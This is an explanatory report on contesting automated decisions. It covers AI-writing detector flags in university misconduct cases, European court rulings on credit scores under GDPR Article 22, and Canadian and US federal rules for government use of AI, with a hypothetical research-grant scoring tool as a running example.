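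The OIA's guidance requires decision-makers to understand a detector's limitations and weigh its result against a range of other evidence. Without this requirement, a flag alone might seem enough to meet the "balance of probability" standard, because 63% of the flags in the example are correct even if only 2% of essays are AI-written. In that case, a university that punished every flagged student would punish 98 innocent people along with 170 guilty ones.

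Other evidence can greatly change the odds that a flagged student used AI. Suppose every honest student can produce dated drafts, but only one in 20 of those who used AI can fake them. In the example with 10% AI-written essays, 850 of the 940 flagged students used AI. But among the flagged students with drafts, about 43 used AI and 90 did not, so about two-thirds of this group are innocent.

Some universities ignored such evidence. One accused a postgraduate because of a Turnitin score and false references, and the student supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* reports the ombudsman's concern that the university had not shown why this evidence failed to persuade it. The university agreed to reconsider. In another OIA case, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with earlier work but did not share all of that work with the student,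 so the student couldn't comment on the comparison. The detector had already flagged one of the student's previous essays, and the university had accepted that no AI was involved. It cleared the student again when it reconsidered the new case.

Universities often test a flag with an oral examination, or viva, but this has its own risks. In one case, the university held a viva without first showing the student any evidence, and the student said the long delay after the deadline had affected their recall. The university asked about the subject but never about how the student had written the work, and the OIA decided that the viva alone was not enough. In another case, an international student said in the viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The misconduct panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The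 transcript showed no such admission, and the panel had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) uses this case to argue that detection is unfair to international students.

One student admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. The OIA rejected the student's complaint because the university had considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken answers. It also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who had run a marker's feedback through a detector to argue that AI had written part of it.

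When the OIA upholds one of these complaints, it usually recommends that the university reconsider its decision, and does not itself rule on whether the student used AI. The published cases do not show how often students win, because the OIA chooses them for their lessons. According to its annual report, the OIA found 61% of all complaints about academic discipline not justified in 2025, and complaints about AI were not growing rapidly. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light. About 14% of all complaints in 2025 came too early, before the university had finished its own procedures, mostly from students who felt they had waited too long.

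### What the courts decided

In January 2026 a New York judge annulled a finding against Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University. His history professor had given his essay a zero and reported him after Turnitin gave it an AI-writing score of 100%. According to *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Newby denied using AI and submitted two contrary detector results that his parents had obtained. The integrity officer notified him that the professor had "found you responsible". The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. Each had apparently left the judgement to the other, so neither independently decided whether the score was right.

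Marber held that the professor's email undermined the charge and left the finding without a valid basis. Adelphi had also broken its own rules by denying Newby an adviser, ignoring his detector results, and letting the officer who issued the finding decide the appeal. Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record but did not grant the tuition refund he had asked for. She did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate or whether Newby had used AI.

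Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam, lost on appeal. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the hearing panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, on irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's exam answers, and on inconsistencies in his testimony, rather than on detector evidence. Yang objected that the panel had admitted an AI-probability score and that he had received a link to some AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months and could challenge them at a full hearing. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, a federal court had dismissed a separate suit in October 2025, partly because Yang had received detailed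 notice and had access to an advocate and an appeal.

Yang had a much fuller hearing than Newby, but using experienced graders instead of software doesn't eliminate false flags. Brown's account mentions no test of how often the graders wrongly flag work.

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, examined the facts more closely. In three rulings in the summer of 2026, it required universities to establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules*. All three cases concerned faulty references. A Groningen student said that ChatGPT had garbled his bibliography when he asked it to reorganise the list, and he had an earlier version without the errors. The university found fraud because three sources cited in the text were missing from the bibliography and it assumed they were invented.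 The judge searched for them online and found a matching source for each. He ruled that the student had been careless, which the marker could punish with a lower grade.

A Rotterdam student lost her case because she had used ChatGPT to compile whole bibliographies without properly declaring it. A Maastricht student denied using AI and blamed her errors on dyslexia, a poor internet connection and incomplete notes, but the notes she gave the court didn't contain the errors. The judge had no conclusive proof and decided that fraud was the best explanation, which seems a lower standard than "beyond reasonable doubt".

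Invented references also counted against a master's student in Dubai, where a court upheld his dismissal over an AI-written thesis (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*). Both sides can look up such references, as the Groningen judge did.

Munich's administrative court (VG München) considered AI-detection software in *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), a case about an applicant's admission essay. The court put the burden of proof on the university but allowed prima facie proof, in which typical signs of cheating are enough unless the accused shows that the case is an exception. Software can supply this proof together with an independent check by academics who know such work. The academics can point to marked differences from other applicants' essays or from the applicant's earlier work. DFN's *Täuschung durch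 KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024), a set of legal slides, describes the software's role as subordinate.

| Body | What the university must show | Access to the evidence | Weight of a detector result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIA | Misconduct on the balance of probability | The student must get all of it, including detector reports | One item to weigh against others |
| New York court (Newby) | A rational basis, and substantial compliance with its own rules | Not decided, but the university must consider the student's evidence | Accuracy not decided |
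| Minnesota appeal court (Yang) | Substantial evidence for the finding | Months of notice and a full hearing were enough | The panel did not rely on it |
| Dutch Council of State | Fraud beyond reasonable doubt | Not the issue in these cases | Not the issue in these cases |
| Munich court | Prima facie proof, which the applicant can rebut | Not the issue in this case | Can support proof if academics check independently |

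### A flag as the start of a conversation

Turnitin warns that its AI report "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". There is still a good case for keeping detectors as a prompt for lecturers to reread an essay and talk to its author. The University of Melbourne stresses that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation. Without a detector, lecturers will still have suspicions, and a hunch about "unnatural" English may be less accurate than the software and just as unfair to second-language writers. Undetected cheating is also unfair to students who do their own work.

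Whether false flags are acceptable depends mostly on what happens to students after they are flagged. If each of the 940 flagged students in the first example has a 15-minute talk with the lecturer, the 90 innocent ones lose a total of about 22 hours. If each case takes six months, as Madeleine's did, those 90 students spend a total of 45 years waiting, partly while applying for jobs.

A conversation can also turn into an interrogation. The international student's remark about synonyms was treated as an admission, and Newby's professor reported that Newby had denied using AI but "did use grammarly". Grammarly has generative features, but many students use it only to correct their English. Lecturers should show the student the report beforehand, ask how she wrote the essay, and let her correct the written note of what she said. They could also invite some students whose essays the detector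 did not flag, so that an invitation does not imply an accusation.

If the lecturer still suspects misconduct, the university can charge the student on other evidence, such as invented references or an inability to explain her own argument. The student should see the detector's score, but the panel could decide the case without it. If the other evidence is too weak to support a finding, the panel should dismiss the case. ACU says it did this whenever the score was the only evidence.

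Universities can also rely less on detection by changing what they assess. Goldbach wants them to grade how students develop and defend their work, citing research that England's regulator published in November 2026. The research found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement. The University of Sydney's "two-lane" system allows AI in some assessments, where a detector's flag would be no reason to suspect misconduct.

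## Credit scores and the right to contest them in Europe

When a lender in the EU turns someone down because of a credit score, that person can have a right to an explanation and a right to contest the decision, both enforceable in court. This is stronger protection than students get from the ombudsman in England and Wales, who usually recommends that a university reconsider. The leading cases on these rights come from credit scoring, which affects a great many people. SCHUFA, the dominant German credit agency, holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

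### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It treated the right as a general prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody invokes the right or complains.

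There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The court expects national laws that authorise automated decisions to include the same rights.

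To contest a decision, people need to know how the organisation reached it. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. An organisation can try to avoid all these duties by arguing that its score is not a decision, that a person made the decision, or that the effect was minor. Most of the litigation has been about the first two arguments.

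### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

In July 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, a German consumer lender. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her, but it gave the bank a score of 85.96% for her, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms. It called the factors and their weights a trade secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

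The regional data protection regulator accepted this answer. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could count as a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

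The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, so it doesn't turn every credit score into a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly draws strongly on the score, while one that refuses 40 after looking at their income and savings probably doesn't. The court set no figure for the cases in between.

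If a score does count as a decision, the agency needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German law might provide one, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. That section requires the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method. But it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation, and the court seriously doubted that it met EU requirements.

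The German government has drafted a replacement, section 37a. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomes the draft's aim of legal certainty but objects to its complete ban on using people's addresses. Consumers may support the ban, because a score based on a person's address can be lowered by their neighbours' debts.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The second ruling arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

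An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. The decision became final, but the agency sent nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce it. CK sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

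In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two more years.

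If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

CK may be unable to verify an explanation that is simple enough for her to understand. The agency's "equal weighting" explanation was short and clear, but it didn't account for her rejection. The court requires the agency to explain the difference between the score it showed her and the one it gave the operator. But if the evidence consists of the formula and other customers' scores, an authority or court may have to examine it for her, and they need the expertise to do so.

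### What national courts did next

On 19 November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden ruled in favour of the woman who had been denied a €5,000 loan, more than seven years after she applied for it. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, starting with the data that influenced the score most, and why those data help to predict repayment. It must also say whether it used data about her neighbourhood, how different data would have changed the result, and why a score of 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formula secret. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of many factors, but for every application it requested a SCHUFA score designed for its own loans, and the court found this reliance strong enough to support her claim.

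The court ordered the regulator to intervene and let it choose the measures, rather than ordering SCHUFA directly to do any of this. The ruling also does not give her the loan.

Other German courts disagreed about who had to prove that a score was decisive, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. A court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's scores were decisive, given its central role in the credit market, and awarded €3,000 in damages. A Bamberg court awarded €1,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific evidence about each refusal, and OLG München (2025) rejected a claim because the claimant had not shown that a business relied mainly on the score in his case. Such evidence is hard to get because the applicant doesn't see the lender's file.

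Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, dealt with this problem on 21 October 2026. Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that consumers need only show that a company received their score and decided against them at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. If it was, the information SCHUFA sent the claimants in 2023 was insufficient.

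*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a table one person received, which listed every score SCHUFA had passed on about him in the previous 12 months, along with risk ratings for types of data such as past payment problems. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference. The table gave him plenty of data, but he could not have used it to identify a mistake.

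Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Pfitzer thinks it makes proof considerably easier, while Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, thinks it brings clarity but also higher hurdles. Both have a point, since the presumption helps people who have been refused, but the court also set aside four judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden. The claimants must first establish there that they were entitled to a fuller explanation, and for now SCHUFA doesn't have to tell them anything more.

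People who have not yet been refused gain little from the judgments. The lawyer Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts") that they set a dangerous course. A tenant who wants to understand her score before she looks for a flat cannot point to a decision against her, although an early explanation could prevent a refusal.

Austria's supreme administrative court similarly held in June 2026 that profiling counts as a decision only if it is decisive for a specific further decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It set aside a lower court's ruling against a company.

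### SCHUFA's new score

Besides changing its letters, SCHUFA introduced a score in March 2026 that consumers can calculate themselves, according to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026). It has 12 criteria, each worth a published number of points, whereas the old system could draw on more than 250 factors. The Wiesbaden court had cited the announcement of this score against SCHUFA, on the grounds that a company planning to publish its future method had little reason to leave an individual's old result unexplained.

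SCHUFA now shows consumers and businesses the same score. BIIA notes that it used to show consumers a "basic score" that was different from the one businesses saw. A person could therefore see a good score and still be refused because of a worse one, much as happened to CK in Austria.

Publishing the points has not ended the complaints. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected reports from people whose rating fell from "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. These reports can't establish how common such drops are, but they illustrate a limit of transparency. Consumers can now find and correct wrong entries, but someone who thinks the points are unfair has nothing to correct if every entry is right.

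### How courts decide whether a person was really involved

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, writes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that this qualification has "long been a concern". If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone approve automated results without reviewing them.

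The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such involvement in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said specialist staff looked into each case and two of them had to agree before it closed an account permanently. A lower court had accepted this as real human involvement.

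The appeal court found that the role of Uber's staff was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and it had not discussed the accusations with the drivers before closing their accounts. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation. In the Ola case, the court also required the company to explain automated decisions about drivers, including its use of a fraud probability score.

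Uber failed because it lacked evidence for its description of the process. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, since only the company knows what its staff read and how long they took. The German presumption does something similar for credit scores. A company that wants to rely on human involvement should therefore record not only its overrides but also what reviewers looked at besides the score and what the person said in their defence.

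The test in the SCHUFA ruling is how closely the outcome follows the score, while the test in the Uber ruling is what the reviewers did. The two tests usually agree, because reviewers who don't read the files approve nearly every automated result. They could conflict if a score were very accurate. A loan officer might read every file carefully and still agree with the score 98% of the time. She would pass the Uber test, but a court that looked only at outcomes might conclude that the bank drew strongly on the score. PayTechLaw advises lenders to document how much weight they gave the score and other criteria, which would help to resolve such a case.

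So far, people in Germany have sued only SCHUFA, not the lenders. In a case decided by Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025), a customer complained about both the agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. Complaining about both makes sense because the agency knows how it produced the score and the supplier knows how it used the score.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

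The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The regulator refers to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

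A UK lender may now usually refuse credit automatically without relying on one of the three old exceptions. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on it, and give them a way to get human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so it is now clear that a token check is not enough. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling. The regulator's draft guidance adds the practical requirements described earlier and, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, gives "decision" a wide meaning. That wide meaning matters for credit agencies because UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have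 to follow it.

The new UK rule shifts work onto the person assessed, because an automated decision stands unless they challenge it. People who don't understand the notice or have no time to respond lose most of the protection. The EU rule instead forbids an organisation to make the automated decision without a valid exception, and a regulator can act before anyone complains.

### The AI Act and the changes of 2026

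The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals, but not software that detects financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

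Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes those effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

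Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. A bank would still have to explain a refusal even if a loan officer had carefully considered the score. The Act entitles the applicant only to an explanation, not a new decision, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on this in May 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the fixed dates also cover the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about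 them. The European Commission's proposal for the postponement did not cover the chapter containing Article 86, but that article depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before the new date.

The Commission also proposed changing Article 22. At present an organisation struggles to argue that automation is "necessary" for a contract if its staff could make the decision. The proposal would have allowed automation even then. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that a draft by the member states dropped this change. By June 2026 there was a deal on the AI Act amendments but not on the data protection proposals. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says the two had "diverged sharply". The German court applied the original Article 22 when it ruled on SCHUFA that October.

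### Would a grant applicant have these rights?

None of these cases concerned research funding, but much of the reasoning applies to it. Suppose the marine biologist applies in her own name to a foundation in the EU, the foundation's AI system gives her reef proposal 48 out of 100, and this score leads to her rejection.

A proposal's score is very probably its author's personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. A proposal similarly reflects its author's knowledge and judgement, and a score is a comment on the proposal. The author can therefore ask for the score under the ordinary right of access, even if people made the final decision.

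To use Article 22, the applicant would have to show that the rejection was solely automated and affected her significantly. Whether it was solely automated depends on what staff did. This condition was probably met in the CRANE call, where the tool rejected proposals before anyone had read them, but probably not at the "la Caixa" Foundation, if a court accepts the two reviewers' quick reading as genuine.

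Whether the second condition is met depends on what the grant pays for, as it did in the CRANE call. In the Austrian case, the refusal of a €10 phone contract was treated as falling within these rules, so losing a fellowship that pays the applicant's salary should qualify.

If both conditions are met, the foundation needs an exception. It could hardly argue that a grant contract requires automation when experts have always read proposals. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who can't apply without agreeing to AI screening has little choice. National law could authorise the screening, but it would have to include safeguards. Without a valid exception, the foundation broke the law by rejecting her this way, and offering an appeal afterwards would not make the rejection lawful.

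Organisations have none of these rights, because the GDPR protects only living individuals. This matters in research funding, since many funders require the application to come from the university, which also receives the money.

| Right | Researcher who applies in her own name | University or company that applies |
|---|---|---|
| To see the score | Very probably | No |
| Not to face a solely automated rejection | Yes, if it affects her significantly | No |
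| To get an explanation of how the system reached the score | Yes, if Article 22 applies | No |
| To get human intervention and contest the result | Yes, if the funder relies on a valid exception | No |
| To get an explanation under the AI Act | Not for an ordinary project grant | No |

If a university applies and names the biologist as project leader, she falls between the two columns. The proposal and score still contain data about her, but the foundation could argue that it rejected the university and affected her only indirectly. Her best reply is that funders judge the project leader as well as the project, and that she may lose her post without the grant. The university would have to rely on the funder's own rules or, if the funder is a public body, on administrative law. The ERC and other EU bodies follow a separate data protection regulation, with nearly the same rule as Article 22.

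Even with a right to an explanation, an applicant might not learn much. It is easy to explain how different data would have changed a score based on 12 criteria and a table of points, but a language model reads thousands of words and has no list of inputs to vary. Scoring the proposal again without one section, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, would only show her which part of the proposal to examine. A funder that must explain its scores has a good reason to use a few separate criteria and keep a record of the passages that led to each mark.

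The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include research grants. The nearest entries cover essential public benefits, admission to education, and recruitment, and an ordinary project grant fits none of them. But software used to rank candidates for a doctoral scholarship that includes a university place, or for a fellowship that is also a job at the host institute, may be helping to decide on admission or recruitment. From December 2027, those candidates could have a right to an explanation, a right that applicants for ordinary project grants lack.

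## Canadian and US federal rules for government use of AI

Europe's rules on automated decisions give rights to individuals, so a university that loses a grant because of a low score has none of these rights. Canadian and US federal rules instead place duties on the government body that uses the AI system, and many of those duties apply before the system scores anyone.

### What the Canadian directive covers

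Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, revised it in June 2025. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canada.

The directive applies to about 97 federal bodies, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the system only assists the official who decides, for example by showing them a score or a summary. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having a person sign the rejection, as organisations in Europe have tried to do with Article 22. Simple rule-based software is also covered if it stands in for someone's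 judgement, but a program that only checks whether every box on a form is filled in is not.

The directive covers grants, since the questionnaire that departments must complete gives "grants and contributions" as an example of decisions about economic interests (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). But the funder has to be one of the 97 bodies, so a private foundation or a university would have no duties under the directive. The guide describes protected clients as individuals and businesses, so a company applying for a grant is protected, but it is less clear whether a university applicant would be.

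### How the answers become a level

Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (safeguards). Answers can earn up to 169 points for risk and 77 for mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise, the risk score doesn't change.

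The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Systems scoring up to 25% are at Level I (little or no impact), those from 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), those from 51% to 75% at Level III (high), and the rest at Level IV (very high). Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they have to describe the system as built.

Suppose the imagined foundation is a Canadian department. Its language model scores 1,000 research proposals, and the department rejects the lowest-scoring 400 without anyone reading them. The Secretariat's guidance gives the maximum points for each area but not the points for each answer, so the points in this example are assumptions.

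| Area | Maximum | Assumed score | Main reasons for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | Applicants have complained about the existing process |
| System | 17 | 8 | It analyses text, and an outside company developed it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | It learned from patterns in data and is hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | It concerns grants |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | It replaces judgement, applies to everyone, and can affect careers for years |
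| Data | 55 | 26 | It uses personal information and free text |
| Total | 169 | 92 | |

Without the deduction, the tool is at Level III:

92 ÷ 169 = 54%.

With the deduction, it is at Level II:

92 × 0.85 = 78.2, and 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46%.

The department gets the deduction with 62 mitigation points but not with 61, because 80% of 77 is 61.6. The deduction would make the same difference for any risk score between about 86 and 99.

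The scoring can also understate the harm a grant tool does. Questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. Several of the impact questions concern matters such as health and the environment, where a tool for rejecting grant proposals would score low even if it could end a researcher's career. Because the questionnaire adds all the scores together, the total can be low despite a serious risk in one area.

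### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 revision, lists the duties below. The final version numbers some clauses differently, so details may have changed too.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
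| Notice that the department uses the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | General description online | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement | Staff can override the system | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Senior official in charge of the programme | As Level I | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

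At Level II, the department would have to let an expert from a university, a contractor or another part of government examine the tool. It would then have to publish the review or a summary. Applicants would learn about the tool before they applied. The marine biologist whose reef proposal scored 48 would also get an explanation of the main factors behind her score and how officers had used it. That is more than any funder in the earlier sections offered. But the department could still reject her proposal without anyone reading it, much as CRANE did.

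At Level III, a person would have to make the final decision and check the tool's recommendation for accuracy. In this example, one mitigation point therefore determines whether a person has to judge the 400 proposals. Level III doesn't guarantee a careful reading, though. The draft sets no limit on workload, so an officer with twelve minutes per proposal could meet the requirements.

The rules on recourse are the same at every level. The department must tell applicants how to challenge the decision, and the draft adds that these routes must be "timely, effective, and easy to access". The draft doesn't specify who should hear a challenge or whether that person must be able to overturn the result on its merits, so a funder that hears only complaints about procedure might argue that it complies.

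The draft requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use the records to correct problems. If officers kept restoring acoustic proposals that the tool had scored low, the department would have to investigate.

### How well Canadian departments comply

It is unclear how many systems should have an assessment but don't. In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. Secretariat staff proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system launches. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. The proposal came five years after the directive took effect, which suggests that checks had been weak.

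A public register of government AI was first released in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it, which belonged to 42 federal bodies, and found that 86% were for internal use. Comparing 409 with the number of published assessments would not give a compliance rate, because a system that affects no decision about a client doesn't need an assessment. But a system for internal use may still need one. For example, only staff use a tool that ranks benefit claims for officers, but it can affect every claimant.

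Das and colleagues also found that the register obscures the human judgement and training needed to run the systems. They call this "visibility without contestability". An applicant might learn from the register that a department uses a scoring tool, but not who can overrule it. The study examined the register's entries and not the systems, so it can't show whether a department that describes its human checks badly also carries them out badly.

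Under Canada's federal rules, a department may owe little to people affected by an AI system at the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used to manage employment insurance work give it a risk score of 30, which puts it at Level I, the lowest. The department reordered its work to give priority to active claims. Ordering a queue can do harm, as it can with grant proposals, but the assessment lists no requirement for expert review or notice. This complied with the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required neither at Level I. The draft for the 2025 revision extends notice to all levels, so claimants further down the queue would know that software was involved.

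Even with full compliance, the directive would not cover every government system. The Canada Revenue Agency, for example, is exempt because of the law that created it. Internal reviewers warned in an unpublished report that the rules were too narrow and could damage public trust, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*.

### The US memorandum

The US rules date from 3 April 2025, the last day of the NEH cancellations. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually known as M-25-21, directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster but attaches conditions to "high-impact" uses. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that had separate categories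 for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

A use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and liberties, health, and access to education, employment, government programmes and critical government resources. A use that meets this test is high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

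The memorandum lists 15 types of use presumed to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, predicting crime and deciding on federal loans. An agency that thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary.

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow a set of minimum practices, including testing the system before launch under conditions close to real use. If the vendor won't share the model, staff can still run test cases through it and study the results. For a grant tool, they could run the planted-flaw experiments described earlier.

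The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, costs and data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the tool for harm and changes in performance, and train the people who use it. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and a way for users and the public to give feedback where appropriate.

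US agencies must give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". This is stronger than the Canadian wording in one respect, because it requires the review itself and not just information about existing ways to challenge a decision. But "when appropriate" gives agencies a lot of discretion. An agency that has always treated funding decisions as final could claim that appeals are not appropriate for grants.

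Agencies can avoid some of these duties. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

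Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. It is unclear how many systems met the deadline or how many systems agencies switched off. Agencies have to publish an annual list of their AI uses. The memorandum does not require them to publish impact assessments or test results, though OMB can request these. NSF's December 2025 list included the tool for checking resubmitted proposals, described earlier. Applicants can learn from such an entry that a tool is in use without finding out whether it works.

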